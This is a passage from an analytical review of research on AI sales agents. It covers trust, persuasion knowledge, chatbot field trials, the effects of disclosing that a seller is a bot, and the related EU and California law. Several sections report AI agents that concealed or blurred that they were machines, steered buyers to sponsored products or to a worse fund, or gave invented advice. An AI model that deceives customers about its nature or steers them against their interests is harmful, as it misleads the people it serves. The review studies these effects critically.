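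Verbeke and colleagues tried to address the last possibility by including five characteristics in one statistical model: adaptiveness, selling-related knowledge, cognitive aptitude, engagement with the work, and uncertainty about what the job requires. They report that the five together explain 32 per cent of the variation in performance and adaptiveness has a coefficient of 0.27 with the others held constant.

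These results look too good. The coefficient for each characteristic is identical to its simple correlation with performance, and the 32 per cent equals the sum of the five squared correlations. That would be right if the five characteristics were practically unrelated, but in the paper's own table adaptiveness correlates at 0.41 with cognitive aptitude, 0.32 with engagement and 0.30 with knowledge. Entering the table's correlations into the same kind of model gives about 17 per cent for all five characteristics together and a coefficient of about 0.12 for adaptiveness. These corrected figures are rough, because most of the correlations between the characteristics come from only three or four studies each. Even so, more than half of the apparent contribution of adaptiveness may come from other qualities of the people who adapt.

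To compare these coefficients in terms of sales, suppose sellers' annual sales have a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the average, so roughly two thirds of sellers fall within 40 per cent of it. A seller one standard deviation more adaptive than average would then sell about 11 per cent more with a coefficient of 0.27, or about 5 per cent more with 0.12. Both estimates assume that adaptive selling causes the extra sales and that performance ratings can stand in for sales.

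Franke and Park controlled for sellers' gender and experience and also tested the direction of some links. Their results suggest that adaptive selling makes sellers more customer-oriented, and that job satisfaction improves performance, rather than the reverse. But a statistical model of survey correlations can compare only the explanations included in it. A better territory, for example, could still raise both a seller's adaptiveness and their sales. Claro and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions from their own correlations.

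The online courses described earlier show how far a correlation can overstate an effect, since the training explained very little of the trained associates' higher sales. Those courses taught product knowledge, which correlates with performance about as strongly as adaptiveness does. A comparable test of adaptive selling would train a random half of a sales force to adapt, or have the same sellers use a fixed pitch with some customers and adapt to others, and then compare revenue.

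### What trust does for a sale

The seller in the appliance shop could adjust only because the woman told him about the baby's bedroom. Customers who trust a seller tell him more and believe more of what he says. Trusting a seller usually means believing that he is competent and that he will consider the customer's interests. A seller who recommends the cheaper machine because it is quieter gives the customer reason to believe both.

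In *Customer Trust in the Salesperson* (1999), John Swan, Michael Bowers and Lynne Richardson pooled the available studies and found that trust had a moderate association with customers' attitudes, intentions and purchases. Social scientists usually call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate. At that level, trust would account for about 9 per cent of the variation, close to the figure for adaptiveness.

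Robert Palmatier and colleagues published a 2006 meta-analysis of relationship marketing, the practice of investing in lasting ties with customers. They found that these ties helped sellers most in services, in business markets, and when the customer's relationship was with a person rather than a firm. Objective performance was most closely associated with a combined measure of relationship quality, which includes trust, and least closely with the customer's commitment alone. Conflict was especially damaging to relationships, so one badly handled complaint may undo much of a seller's work in building them.

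Trust has the same problem of cause and effect as adaptiveness. Customers who are happy with their purchases come to trust the salesperson, and they also buy again. Patricia Doney and Joseph Cannon addressed this in *An Examination of the Nature of Trust in Buyer–Seller Relationships* (1997), using data from more than 200 purchasing managers. Managers who trusted a supplier and its salesperson expected to do more business with them in future. But once Doney and Cannon controlled for the supplier's performance and the managers' past experience with it, trust had no detectable influence on which supplier the managers chose for the current purchase.

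Lawrence Crosby, Kenneth Evans and Deborah Cowles had found something similar among life insurance customers in 1990. Future sales opportunities depended mostly on trust and satisfaction, while turning an opportunity into a sale depended more on the seller's expertise and similarity to the customer. Both studies suggest that trust does more to keep a customer coming back than to close a particular sale, though neither proves it because both relied on surveys.

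If trust increases sales mainly over a long relationship, it should matter less in a five-minute chat about a kettle than in ten years with an insurance agent, and a trial that counts only today's orders will miss most of its value. Customers are also often loyal to the individual salesperson, so a firm that replaces its salespeople may lose some of that loyalty. Claro and colleagues cite research in which loyalty to the salesperson had stronger effects on performance than loyalty to the firm. Whether customers would place similar trust in a machine is a separate question.

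### When customers notice the motive

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn over a lifetime which tactics others use to persuade them, how those tactics work and how to respond. In a shop, customers combine this persuasion knowledge with what they know about the seller and the product.

The central idea is that customers interpret a seller's action differently once they recognise it as a tactic. A customer who takes "This is the last one in stock" at face value gets useful information. If she thinks the seller is trying to hurry her, she treats the claim mainly as evidence about the seller, and may discount it and perhaps the seller's other claims too.

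Customers who recognise a sales tactic may still buy. Friestad and Wright saw customers as having their own goals and using what they know to get a good result. A customer who notices that the seller is eager to close may ask for a discount. Another may know that the seller earns a commission and still conclude that the advice is sound.

Experiments support part of this account. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani compared people who were mentally occupied, as a customer in a conversation usually is, with observers who had attention to spare. When the seller had an obvious ulterior motive, both groups took it into account. When the motive was less obvious, the occupied customers judged the seller more sincere than the observers did. Because the researchers varied these conditions themselves, their results are better evidence of cause and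 effect than a survey correlation. But they measured judgments of the seller, not purchases, and a customer may buy from someone she thinks insincere.

Persuasion knowledge also limits how much a seller can gain by adapting. When the seller in the appliance shop switches to recommending the quieter machine, the woman thinks he has listened to her. If she then learns that he earns a €50 bonus on that model, the same switch looks like a tactic, and she may leave without buying the machine, even though it is quiet and suits her.

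## Do AI agents raise sales where nobody was selling?

Many online shops have nobody to answer a question before a purchase. The experiments suggest that adding a conversational agent to such a shop raises sales. The agent doesn't have to outsell a human to do this, because customers would otherwise get no answer.

### A chatbot for unanswered questions

Fang and colleagues studied a platform that serves customers in more than 100 countries and sells some products itself. It had few human agents and used them mostly for problems after a purchase. Customers who asked about one of the platform's own products before buying normally got an automatic notice that no customer service was available. In September and October 2023, the platform randomly chose about two thirds of these customers to get a language-model chatbot instead. The chatbot answered questions about features, prices, stock and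 delivery, at any hour and in the customer's own language. In all, 29,157 customers got the chatbot and 15,457 got the notice.

Every 1,000 customers who got the notice spent about $1,690, and every 1,000 who got the chatbot spent about $1,960, a rise of 16.3 per cent. With the margin of error, the rise could be from about 5 to 28 per cent, so the true effect could be about a third of the estimate. The estimated rise in conversion is more precise, at 14 to 30 per cent.

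Everyone in the experiment had asked a question, so the persuasion rate is the rise in conversion, 1.31 percentage points, divided by the 94 per cent of customers who would not have bought without the chatbot. That gives 1.4 per cent, meaning the chatbot persuaded about 14 of every 1,000 of these customers.

Few customers ask a question. If one visitor in twenty does, a 1.31-point increase among those who ask is an increase of less than 0.07 points across all visitors. Fang and colleagues also had no data on whether some of these purchases would have happened later without the chatbot. Two of the five researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

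### How much of the gain comes from answering at all?

Some of the 16.3 per cent gain may come from the notice annoying customers. A shop with no chat button doesn't annoy anyone this way, so it should probably expect a smaller gain from adding an agent. The experiment can't show how much smaller, because everyone in it had already tried to ask. Some gain seems likely to remain, because revenue per visitor in Tannenbaum's trial was 10.0 per cent higher with an agent than on control pages that had none.

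Fang and colleagues also studied a group served by human agents and a group in which the chatbot passed questions it could not resolve to a human. The customer counts show that all their comparisons use the same four groups, so readers can calculate each group's results from the published differences.

| Who replied | Customers | Conversion rate | Sales per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (automatic notice) | 15,457 | 6.0% | $1.69 |
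| Human agent | 15,579 | 7.4% | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | 29,157 | 7.3% | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, then a human if needed | 14,888 | 7.8% | $2.11 |

Human agents raised conversion by about 23 per cent compared with the notice, slightly more than the chatbot did. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving customers a decent answer rather than from anything specific to the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues use a different figure as their conservative lower bound for what the AI adds, the 11.5 per cent by which sales in the last group exceeded sales with human agents alone. But that difference is only marginally significant, and the chatbot in that group had human backup. The chatbot alone sold 3.7 per cent more than human agents, with a margin of error from 6 per cent less to 14 per cent more.

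### Which customers and products gained most

The chatbot raised sales by 27.8 per cent among customers who had spent little on the platform in the previous month, and by 6.8 per cent among those who had spent more. The difference between the groups is close to what chance could produce. Fang and colleagues conclude that AI tools help inexperienced shoppers most.

This conclusion should be treated cautiously for the chatbot, which added about 13 buyers per 1,000 customers among both light and heavier spenders. Conversion rose proportionally more among light spenders because fewer of them were buying to begin with (48 per 1,000, against 78). The rest of the gap in sales comes from order size, which fell among heavier spenders and barely changed among light spenders, though neither change is distinguishable from zero.

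The difference between products is clearer. The chatbot raised conversion by 30 per cent for slower-selling products and by 10 per cent for the best sellers. It added about four times as many buyers for the slower sellers as for the best sellers. Slow sellers presumably have fewer reviews, so customers have more to ask about.

### The platform's other AI tools

The platform tested six other uses of language models between October 2023 and June 2024. The table compares the chatbot with the four for which Fang and colleagues had detailed data. An asterisk marks changes that chance could easily explain.

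| Tool | What the control group got | Sales | Conversion | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot before purchase | Notice that nobody was available | +16.3% | +21.7% | +2.1%* |
| Rewriting of search queries | Basic translation of the query | +2.9% | +1.2% | −1.4%* |
| Product descriptions | Existing human-written text, if any | +2.1% | +1.3% | −3.9% |
| Marketing messages | Messages written by staff | +1.6%* | +3.0% | −11.4% |
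| Titles for Google adverts | Titles written by sellers | −4.5%* | −2.3%* | No data |

The gains were smaller where the platform already had something reasonable in place. In the description experiment, English-language products with fewer than 50 words of text sold 6.5 per cent more after the AI added to it, while products with longer descriptions showed no measurable gain. The AI's advert titles drew 10 per cent fewer clicks than the sellers' own, perhaps because the model dropped phrases such as "New Arrival" that attract shoppers. The only figures for the remaining two tools are the platform's own estimates. It estimates that one tool increased success in contesting customers' payment disputes by 15 per cent, and that the other, live translation for human agents, increased satisfaction by 5.2 per cent.

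The evidence that inexperienced shoppers gain more is much stronger for these tools than for the chatbot. Better search results raised sales to light spenders by 7.5 per cent but had no detectable effect on sales to heavier spenders. The description tool produced nearly the same pattern.

A smaller percentage gain can be worth more if more shoppers use the tool. Almost every shopper uses search, but few ask a chatbot questions. Fang and colleagues value the search tool at $2.63 per consumer a year and the chatbot at up to $1.64, out of a total of about $5 for the four tools with positive estimates. The $1.64 looks high because it assumes a typical consumer consults the chatbot every two months.

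### An assistant beside a live presenter

In livestream selling, a presenter shows products on video and viewers buy through links on the screen. The audience can number in the thousands or millions, so one presenter can't answer everyone's questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, tested an assistant that answers questions the presenter misses. They don't name the platform, but the University of Miami (2025) identifies it as Alibaba.

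For five days in February 2021, viewers either saw the assistant's icon or didn't, depending on the last two digits of their account numbers. When a viewer posted a comment that looked like a request for a coupon, product details or help with an order, the icon waved and offered to answer. Viewers could also tap the icon to open a private chat. This was well before language-model chatbots became common in shops, so a newer assistant might do better.

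The researchers analysed 132,199 of the more than 10 million viewers involved. Those who had the assistant placed 3.00 per cent more orders (margin of error from just above zero to about 6 per cent) and spent 10.95 per cent more (about 3 to 19 per cent). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average order grew by almost 8 per cent, whereas on Fang and colleagues' platform it did not grow. Viewers may have chosen more expensive products, which would make part of the effect redirected purchases. Wang and colleagues don't test this, and the margins are wide enough that the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

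The return rate fell from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent, which the study reports as a relative drop of 12.55 per cent. For every 1,000 orders the control group placed, it kept about 960. The other group placed 1,030 and kept about 994, so it kept about 3.5 per cent more orders than the control group.

The assistant seemed to help most with new products with no sales record, and in the streams of popular presenters, where each viewer is less likely to get a reply. This is only suggestive, because the estimates for different kinds of product and presenter overlap. In a follow-up, 150 people recruited from Chinese universities watched a sales video either with or without scenes of the assistant at work. Those who saw the assistant felt better informed, less uncertain and more willing to buy, but also more interrupted. Participants were only imagining they were shopping, and the video showed the assistant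 doing its job well.

### Information or persuasion?

An agent informs a customer when it tells her that a charger will fit the sockets in her country. It persuades her if she buys because it made the charger sound desirable, or because its polished replies made the shop seem trustworthy. (The persuasion rate uses a broader sense of persuasion that includes both.) The distinction matters to the buyer because accurate information usually helps her and persuasion may not. Sales figures alone can't separate the two, and Fang and colleagues say their experiments don't either. The platform gave them no chat transcripts, so they couldn't check what the chatbot had said.

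Return rates are an indirect test of whether AI agents sell by informing customers or by pressuring them. Livestream presenters tend to stress a product's benefits and scarcity to get a quick decision, and Wang and colleagues link this to rash purchases and high return rates. Customers are more likely to regret buying under pressure, and they should get fewer surprises if their questions were answered first. The fall in returns in the livestream experiment therefore suggests that the agent sold by informing customers.

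The chatbot's return-rate result is much less informative. The rate rose by an estimated 2 per cent, with a margin of error from a 9 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. About 18 of every 100 buyers in the chatbot group would not have bought without it. If those 18 returned goods one and a half times as often as everyone else, the overall return rate would rise by about 9 per cent, which the experiment could easily have missed. The share of positive ratings rose by 4.5 per cent, but this increase is only marginally significant and is based on the third of buyers who left a rating.

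Even with larger samples, return rates would have limits as evidence. Disappointed customers may keep a cheap product because sending it back across a border can cost more than it is worth. Customers also don't return a product merely because a cheaper one would have served them equally well. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the agent steered many people to sponsored titles, and they were about as willing as anyone else to keep their book. Low returns are therefore better evidence that an agent isn't causing bad purchases than that it isn't steering customers from one product to another.

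The gains were largest for products that were new, slow-selling or thinly described, which suggests that information matters, since customers lack it in all three cases. Inexperienced shoppers lack it too, but they may also be worse at recognising a sales tactic, so their larger gains could reflect either information or persuasion. Information is probably the larger part of the chatbot's effect, because it was answering questions customers had chosen to ask. To settle this, a shop would have to run an agent that only answers questions alongside one instructed to sell.

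### Shoppers sent by ChatGPT

People also ask general-purpose chatbots what to buy. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began linking shoppers to online shops in August 2024. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) compared visitors from ChatGPT with visitors from other sources on 973 sites. Over the first year, ChatGPT sent 4.9 million visits, which led to about 50,000 purchases, a conversion rate of roughly 1 per cent.

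Visitors from unpaid search results were 13 per cent more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, after adjusting for differences between sites, devices and months. Those who came through affiliate links, for which the shop pays a commission, were 86 per cent more likely. Only visitors from paid social media posts were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. The gap between search and ChatGPT disappeared in several robustness checks, and it reversed on sites selling complex things such as vehicles or business services. Visitors from ChatGPT became more likely to buy over the year, but their average order shrank, so revenue per visit rose only moderately.

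Industry reports disagree wildly about the same question. Kaiser and Schulze cite one that put conversion at 15.9 per cent for visitors from chatbots and 1.8 per cent for unpaid search, and another in which chatbot visitors converted 9 per cent less often than the rest. Their own sample is far broader than a single firm's clients or a hundred sites, which is a good reason to prefer it. (Kaiser works for the company that supplied the data.)

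Even so, none of these figures measures what ChatGPT adds to sales. Some people who followed its links would have found the shop anyway. Others took its advice and later typed in the shop's address, so their purchases appear in the data under a different source. The data also end in July 2025, before ChatGPT offered checkout within the chat or carried advertising.

### What retailers say about their own assistants

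Amazon has since raised Jassy's $10 billion estimate. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, it credited Rufus with "helping deliver nearly $12 billion in incremental annualized sales" (EcommerceBytes, *Amazon Grows Sales 10% in North America in Q4 2025*), or about $40 for each of the 300 million customers who used it. On the results call for the second quarter of 2026, Jassy said that Americans who use Alexa for Shopping spend 40 per cent more per order than those who don't (CX Dive, 2026).

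The 40 per cent figure has the same weakness as the earlier claim that users are 60 per cent more likely to buy. Shoppers are more likely to consult an assistant about a television than about toothpaste, so the orders of those who consult one would be larger even if its advice changed nothing.

The livestream experiment shows how misleading it can be to compare shoppers who use an assistant with those who don't. Among viewers who had the assistant, those who opened it themselves placed about 64 per cent more orders than those who never used it, close to Amazon's 60 per cent. But the random assignment showed that having the assistant raised orders by only 3 per cent on average.

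By a rough calculation, the assistant raised orders by about 12 per cent among the viewers who used it, assuming it had no effect on those who ignored it. If average orders in the control group are set at 100, viewers who had the assistant averaged 103. Those who ignored it averaged about 92 and, treating all users alike, those who used it averaged about 150, which implies that about 19 per cent used it. Without the assistant, its users would have averaged about 134, so most of the 64 per cent gap between them and the viewers who ignored it was there before anyone tapped the icon.

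## Do customers buy less from a seller they know is a machine?

Most of the shoppers in those trials had come to a shop and asked for help. Telephone sellers have a harder job because the people they call can hang up. The best-known test of AI disclosure (telling customers that the seller is a machine) used such calls.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, studied sales calls offering a loan renewal to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. They randomly assigned each customer to a human worker or a voice bot, and also randomized when, if ever, the bot disclosed that it was a bot. All the calls were highly structured. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student's reanalysis, describes the offer as a 24-hour promotion.

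The table sets the purchase rate of the undisclosed bot at 100.

| Caller | When customers learned it was a machine | Relative purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient worker | Does not apply | About 100 |
| Inexperienced worker | Does not apply | About 25 |
| Bot | Never | 100 |
| Bot | Before the conversation | About 20 |
| Bot | After the conversation, before deciding | Higher than with early disclosure |
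| Bot | After deciding | Higher than with early disclosure |

Telling customers early on that the seller was a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. If the undisclosed bot had sold to 10 customers in every 100, the disclosed one would have sold to about 2. Disclosure eliminated the bot's advantage over inexperienced workers and left it selling slightly less than they did.

### Why the disclosed bot sold so little

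Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. In surveys afterwards, they rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues analysed the recordings with software and, according to Sisodiya, found that the undisclosed bot showed as much knowledge and empathy as the proficient workers. They conclude that customers were prejudiced against a competent seller.

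Customers do seem to be prejudiced against machine sellers. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, the same bot sold about five times as much when customers were not told it was a bot. It is less clear that low ratings for knowledge and empathy caused the lost sales, because the experiment randomised the disclosure but not customers' opinions of the bot. A customer who hangs up after ten seconds has heard little evidence of either quality, so the short calls could partly explain the low ratings. Many people may also hang up on any voice that sounds recorded, without judging its competence.

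The penalty was smaller among customers who had used AI applications before, and purchases recovered when disclosure came later. The second result is of limited use because customers who learn the truth after deciding have made their decision believing, or at least not doubting, that the caller was human. Late disclosure is therefore mostly the same as no disclosure, and a firm that adopts it is still selling under a false impression.

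### How far one loan offer can take us

The experiment covered one product from one company. Renewing a loan is a serious commitment, and a customer may want a person to take responsibility for the terms, while someone ordering a phone case may not care. The customers also had not asked for a call, unlike shoppers who choose to click on a chat button. A machine that identifies itself on an unexpected sales call sounds like the automated calls people already dislike.

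The tight script let the bot match proficient workers by leaving them little room to adapt to the customer. Today's language-model agents are not tied to such a script, so the experiment is weak evidence about how they compare with good sellers. It is better evidence that disclosure alone can change what customers do, because the disclosed and undisclosed bots were otherwise the same.

### Truck drivers and a talkative dispatcher

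A larger field experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller penalty. The voice bot of YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, called 11,000 drivers and began some of the calls by introducing itself as AI customer service. The calls were made well before the paper came out. By the end of 2022, when language-model agents were only starting to spread, the platform had already adopted the human-like speech tested in the experiment.

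Disclosure lowered the share of drivers who responded by 11.1 percentage points, from roughly 85 to 74 per cent. But in their online appendix, Xu and colleagues report no detectable change in the length of the calls or in the share of drivers who were interested in the load. In both groups, about 35 per cent of all drivers called were interested, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Perhaps most of the drivers put off by disclosure would have turned the load down anyway.

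This doesn't prove that sellers can disclose that they are machines without losing sales. The drivers were being offered paid work, and they only had to say they were interested, because a person would discuss the price later. The disclosure was also confusing. In the sample transcripts, the bot says it is AI customer service and then, in its next turn, says "I am the dispatcher", so some drivers may have concluded that they were talking to a person.

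Xu and colleagues also gave some bots human-like speech, with interjections such as "mm-hmm" and fillers such as "so, um". The changes below are in percentage points, compared with a plain bot that did not disclose that it was a machine.

| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, disclosed | −11.1 | +0.8* |
| With interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
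| With fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| With both | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| With both, disclosed | +1.8* | +15.0 |

(An asterisk marks changes that chance could easily explain.)

A bot that said "um" and disclosed that it was a machine interested far more drivers than a plain bot that did not disclose it. Among the bots with both kinds of human-like speech, disclosure lowered response by about 5.5 points, half the drop for the plain bot, and again had no clear effect on interest. This suggests that how a bot talks can matter more than whether it discloses that it is a machine.

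### A chatbot called Teddy

Human-like cues also raised completed transactions in a retail experiment, although its result is easy to overrate. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, built a chatbot for an American retailer that buys and resells women's used clothing. The customers were selling clothes to the retailer. They described the items, the bot made a cash offer, and those who accepted gave their details and received a shipping label.

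Schanke and colleagues randomly gave each customer's bot up to three human-like features. These were a social style (a human name, casual language and signs that the bot was typing), a delay that matched a typing speed of 70 words a minute, and a joke just before the offer. About 2.6 per cent of customers completed the transaction when the bot had none of these features, and the rate was 10.8 percentage points higher when it had all three.

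The experiment had only 323 customers, and each of those two groups should have had about an eighth of them. The comparison is therefore between roughly 5 completed transactions and 1. A second trial with 546 customers tested the social style alone and found a gain of about 5 points, which was barely statistically significant. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The plain bot opened with "Hello I am an automated service bot", and the social one with "Hi I'm Teddy", so the social version both added a human touch and removed the disclosure. Some of the gain that Schanke and colleagues attribute to warmth may therefore come from avoiding the disclosure penalty.

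Customers of the more human-like bot were also more sensitive to the amount offered. The experimenters randomly varied the shop's usual offer of $3.50 an item. An extra dollar raised the completion rate by about 15 percentage points when the bot had all three features, but made no detectable difference when it had none. By the same estimates, the gain from the human-like features would vanish at an offer of about $3, so a shop that makes poor offers may gain nothing from giving its bot a name and a sense of humour. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people start to haggle, or to ask whether an offer is fair, when it seems to come from someone who could have offered more.

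Human-like cues in text chatbots have a small positive effect on people's responses. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of 142 papers with 41,642 participants, estimates this effect at about a third of a standard deviation. That average combines behaviour with trust, liking and other responses, so it can't be converted into sales.

### Have people grown used to machines?

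*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) provides the best long-run evidence. It combined 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people who responded to AI or to a human doing the same task. On average, people responded less favourably to the AI, by 0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

Their detailed results, published online as *Descriptive Statistics*, show how the average changed with the date of the studies.

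| Period | All responses | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | −0.19 |

If willingness to buy follows a bell curve and 10 per cent of customers would buy from a person, a d of −0.19 means that about 7 per cent would buy from a machine. The 80 per cent cut that Luo and colleagues found would leave 2 per cent, a d of about −0.8. Their result is much larger than the average effect, even for its own period, so it is not a reliable guide to the usual effect of disclosure.

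The evidence for the decline is convincing for attitudes but weaker for behaviour. In the newest studies, people judged AI about as competent as humans but still liked it somewhat less. The fall in the behavioural effect from −0.32 to −0.19 is small enough to be due to chance. Only 21 of the 440 effects came from field settings, and the studies stop in 2023, so most must predate everyday use of language models.

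Another comparison in the same data may matter more to shops, because many shop assistants are not experts on the products they sell. People preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but showed no preference for human non-experts over AI (0.01). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, similarly found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Buying a kettle probably meets both conditions more often than taking out a loan does.

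Newer experiments don't settle whether disclosure reduces purchases, partly because few of them both test disclosure by a seller and count purchases. De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, ran three experiments with working chatbots. In one, reminding people during the chat that the agent was artificial lowered their trust in the firm, which in turn lowered their stated intention to buy, even though they had known from the start that they were talking to a machine. The effect disappeared when the bot had a more sociable style. In another experiment, disclosure before the chat did no harm, but disclosure during it lowered trust among people who strongly believed that humans are superior to other species.

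This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, who found early disclosure the most damaging. But "early" meant different things. The loan customers heard the disclosure at the start of a call they had not asked for. De Cicco and colleagues told people before a chat began, when the news could set their expectations without interrupting anything. (They first submitted the paper in January 2022, so it too says little about attitudes since ChatGPT.)

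The largest recent experiment, *When AI Disclosure Backfires* by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, measured real purchases, but it labelled review summaries rather than a seller. It randomly varied the summaries that 152,634 people saw on an Asian car-selling platform between November 2024 and August 2025. The summaries listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and they were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human editor, or left unlabelled. Each of the seven groups had about 22,000 people.

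With balanced summaries, the AI label raised dealer appointments by almost a quarter, from 1,752 to 2,164, but cut purchases from 70 to 38. With summaries that listed only strengths, it made almost no difference to purchases (87 with the label, 85 without). Choi and colleagues argue that people trusted the AI more because it seemed to draw on many reviews, and so took the listed weaknesses more seriously. If so, the label reduced sales by making the text more believable. This explanation is only partly convincing, because more believable text should also have increased purchases when the summaries listed only strengths, and it did not. The size of the drop is also uncertain because there were so few purchases. Still, a uniform dislike of machines would not explain the rise in appointments.

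An adviser that people know is a machine can also be very influential. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of them plainly worse. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced good choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the study presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. The study measured which fund people chose, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot they know is a machine can get them to buy more.

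These results suggest that the penalty has shrunk and is now far below 80 per cent for ordinary online shopping. In Tannenbaum's 2026 trial, disclosed agents sold about as well as live-chat staff, though only among visitors who chose to chat. There is no good reason yet to assume that the penalty has gone for unexpected calls about money. The cleanest test would repeat the loan experiment with a language-model agent. In a related trial, *Justification for AI Use*, registered by Grabe and Lübke (2025), such an agent telephones people to arrange appointments. The trial tests whether explaining why the firm uses AI makes people more accepting.

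### When the machine is wrong

Customers may accept a machine as a seller and still stop trusting it after bad advice. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of this by Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two colleagues, published in August 2026. They interviewed 25 people who had received false answers from AI while shopping, then gave 590 consumers in 15 European countries a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product either accurately or with invented information.

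Those who read the false recommendation scored 4.48 on a measure of disappointed expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others. The more disappointed people were, the more they wanted to check the assistant's answers, the less competent they thought it was, and the more they revised their trust. People who had lost trust were less willing to buy the product or use the assistant again. Once the researchers accounted for the loss of trust, the error had no significant further effect on these intentions. A randomly assigned cue about how the system worked did not significantly reduce the disappointment.

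The study can't show how many sales a seller loses by giving a wrong answer, because participants only imagined shopping. In a real shop, a customer who believes a false answer may well buy, and discover the mistake when the parcel arrives. A trial that counts only orders would record the error as a success. The scenarios also didn't include a human assistant making the same mistake. In older research on forecasts, mentioned in the MIT article, people were less forgiving of errors by an algorithm than of errors by a person. If that holds for shopping, an agent has to be more accurate than the staff it replaces to be trusted as much.

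The people interviewed cared little about apologies and wanted the fault fixed. That seems sensible, since telling customers they are talking to AI doesn't correct a wrong price or plug.

### What the law now requires

In the European Union, undisclosed bots are now unlawful in most cases. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Providers of systems that interact directly with people, including chatbots and voice assistants, must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless the circumstances make it obvious. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction.

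That rules out both of the late disclosures that helped the bot in the loan experiment. It still allows firms to tell people before the chat starts, which did no harm in De Cicco and colleagues' experiment. For a European firm, the relevant figure from Luo and colleagues is the disclosed bot's 20, and the undisclosed bot's 100 is mainly of historical interest.

California's rule, in force since July 2019, is older and narrower. According to LegiList's *Bots* (2025), it forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase. Clear and conspicuous disclosure removes the liability. Because the offence depends on intent to deceive, a shop whose unlabelled bot gives accurate answers may not be breaking this law.

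A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have come closer to the European rule by requiring bots to identify themselves at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked what they are (BillTrack50, *Bots*, 2025). It died in committee in August 2025. A separate bill on customer service chatbots, AB 1609, passed the state Assembly on 27 May 2026 and went to the Senate (LegiScan, *Customer service chatbots*, 2026).

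The 2019 law covers online accounts, so it doesn't clearly apply to sales calls like those in the loan experiment. California has a separate rule for automatic dialling devices that play recorded messages. According to a California Assembly analysis, a live person must first say who is calling and why, and ask whether the person called agrees to hear the recording.

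## How do AI agents perform against human sales staff?

An AI agent may sell as well as the people it replaces, even if it tells customers it is a machine. Fang and colleagues found no clear difference between a chatbot and human agents, but they studied only one platform. Tannenbaum's 2026 trial compared the two on 20 websites, as part of a larger experiment on 100.

### Chat staff on 20 websites

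The trial ran from May to September 2026 and covered 14.8 million visitors. Sixty of the sites were online shops, 25 sold hotel rooms, holiday rentals or tours, and 15 sold services such as language courses. Software randomly assigned visitors to pages with no agent, an agent called Javo, or an agent built on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Javo is an open-weight model further trained on 4.6 million conversations in which people wanted to buy or book something. Both agents used the same chat window, identified themselves as AI in their greeting, and could search the same catalogue. The GPT-5.2 agent had extra instructions from a professional sales trainer.

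Twenty of the sites already had staffed live chat, and some visitors to those sites chatted with the site's own employees instead. These 59 employees sold furniture, beauty products, hotel rooms and holiday rentals, and kept their usual shifts, tools and incentives.

| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1 to +14.9% |
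| No agent | Conversion, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1 to +11.9% |
| General-purpose agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2 to +22.6% |
| General-purpose agent | Conversion, engaged visitors | +21.6% | +16.9 to +26.3% |
| Human chat staff | Conversion, engaged visitors | +0.5% | −5.0 to +6.0% |

On the staffed sites, 11.26 per cent of visitors who wrote to Javo converted, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who wrote to an employee. Customers who filled in a survey rated the two almost equally (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5).

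A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with an employee, or about 53 cents and $30 per customer who converted. The figure for employees includes all the costs of employing someone, while Javo's covers only computing and monitoring, so a shop that rents the agent would presumably pay more than 6 cents.

### Do the figures fit together?

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the paper mentions no study registration or independent statistical review. These are reasons to check whether the results agree with each other.

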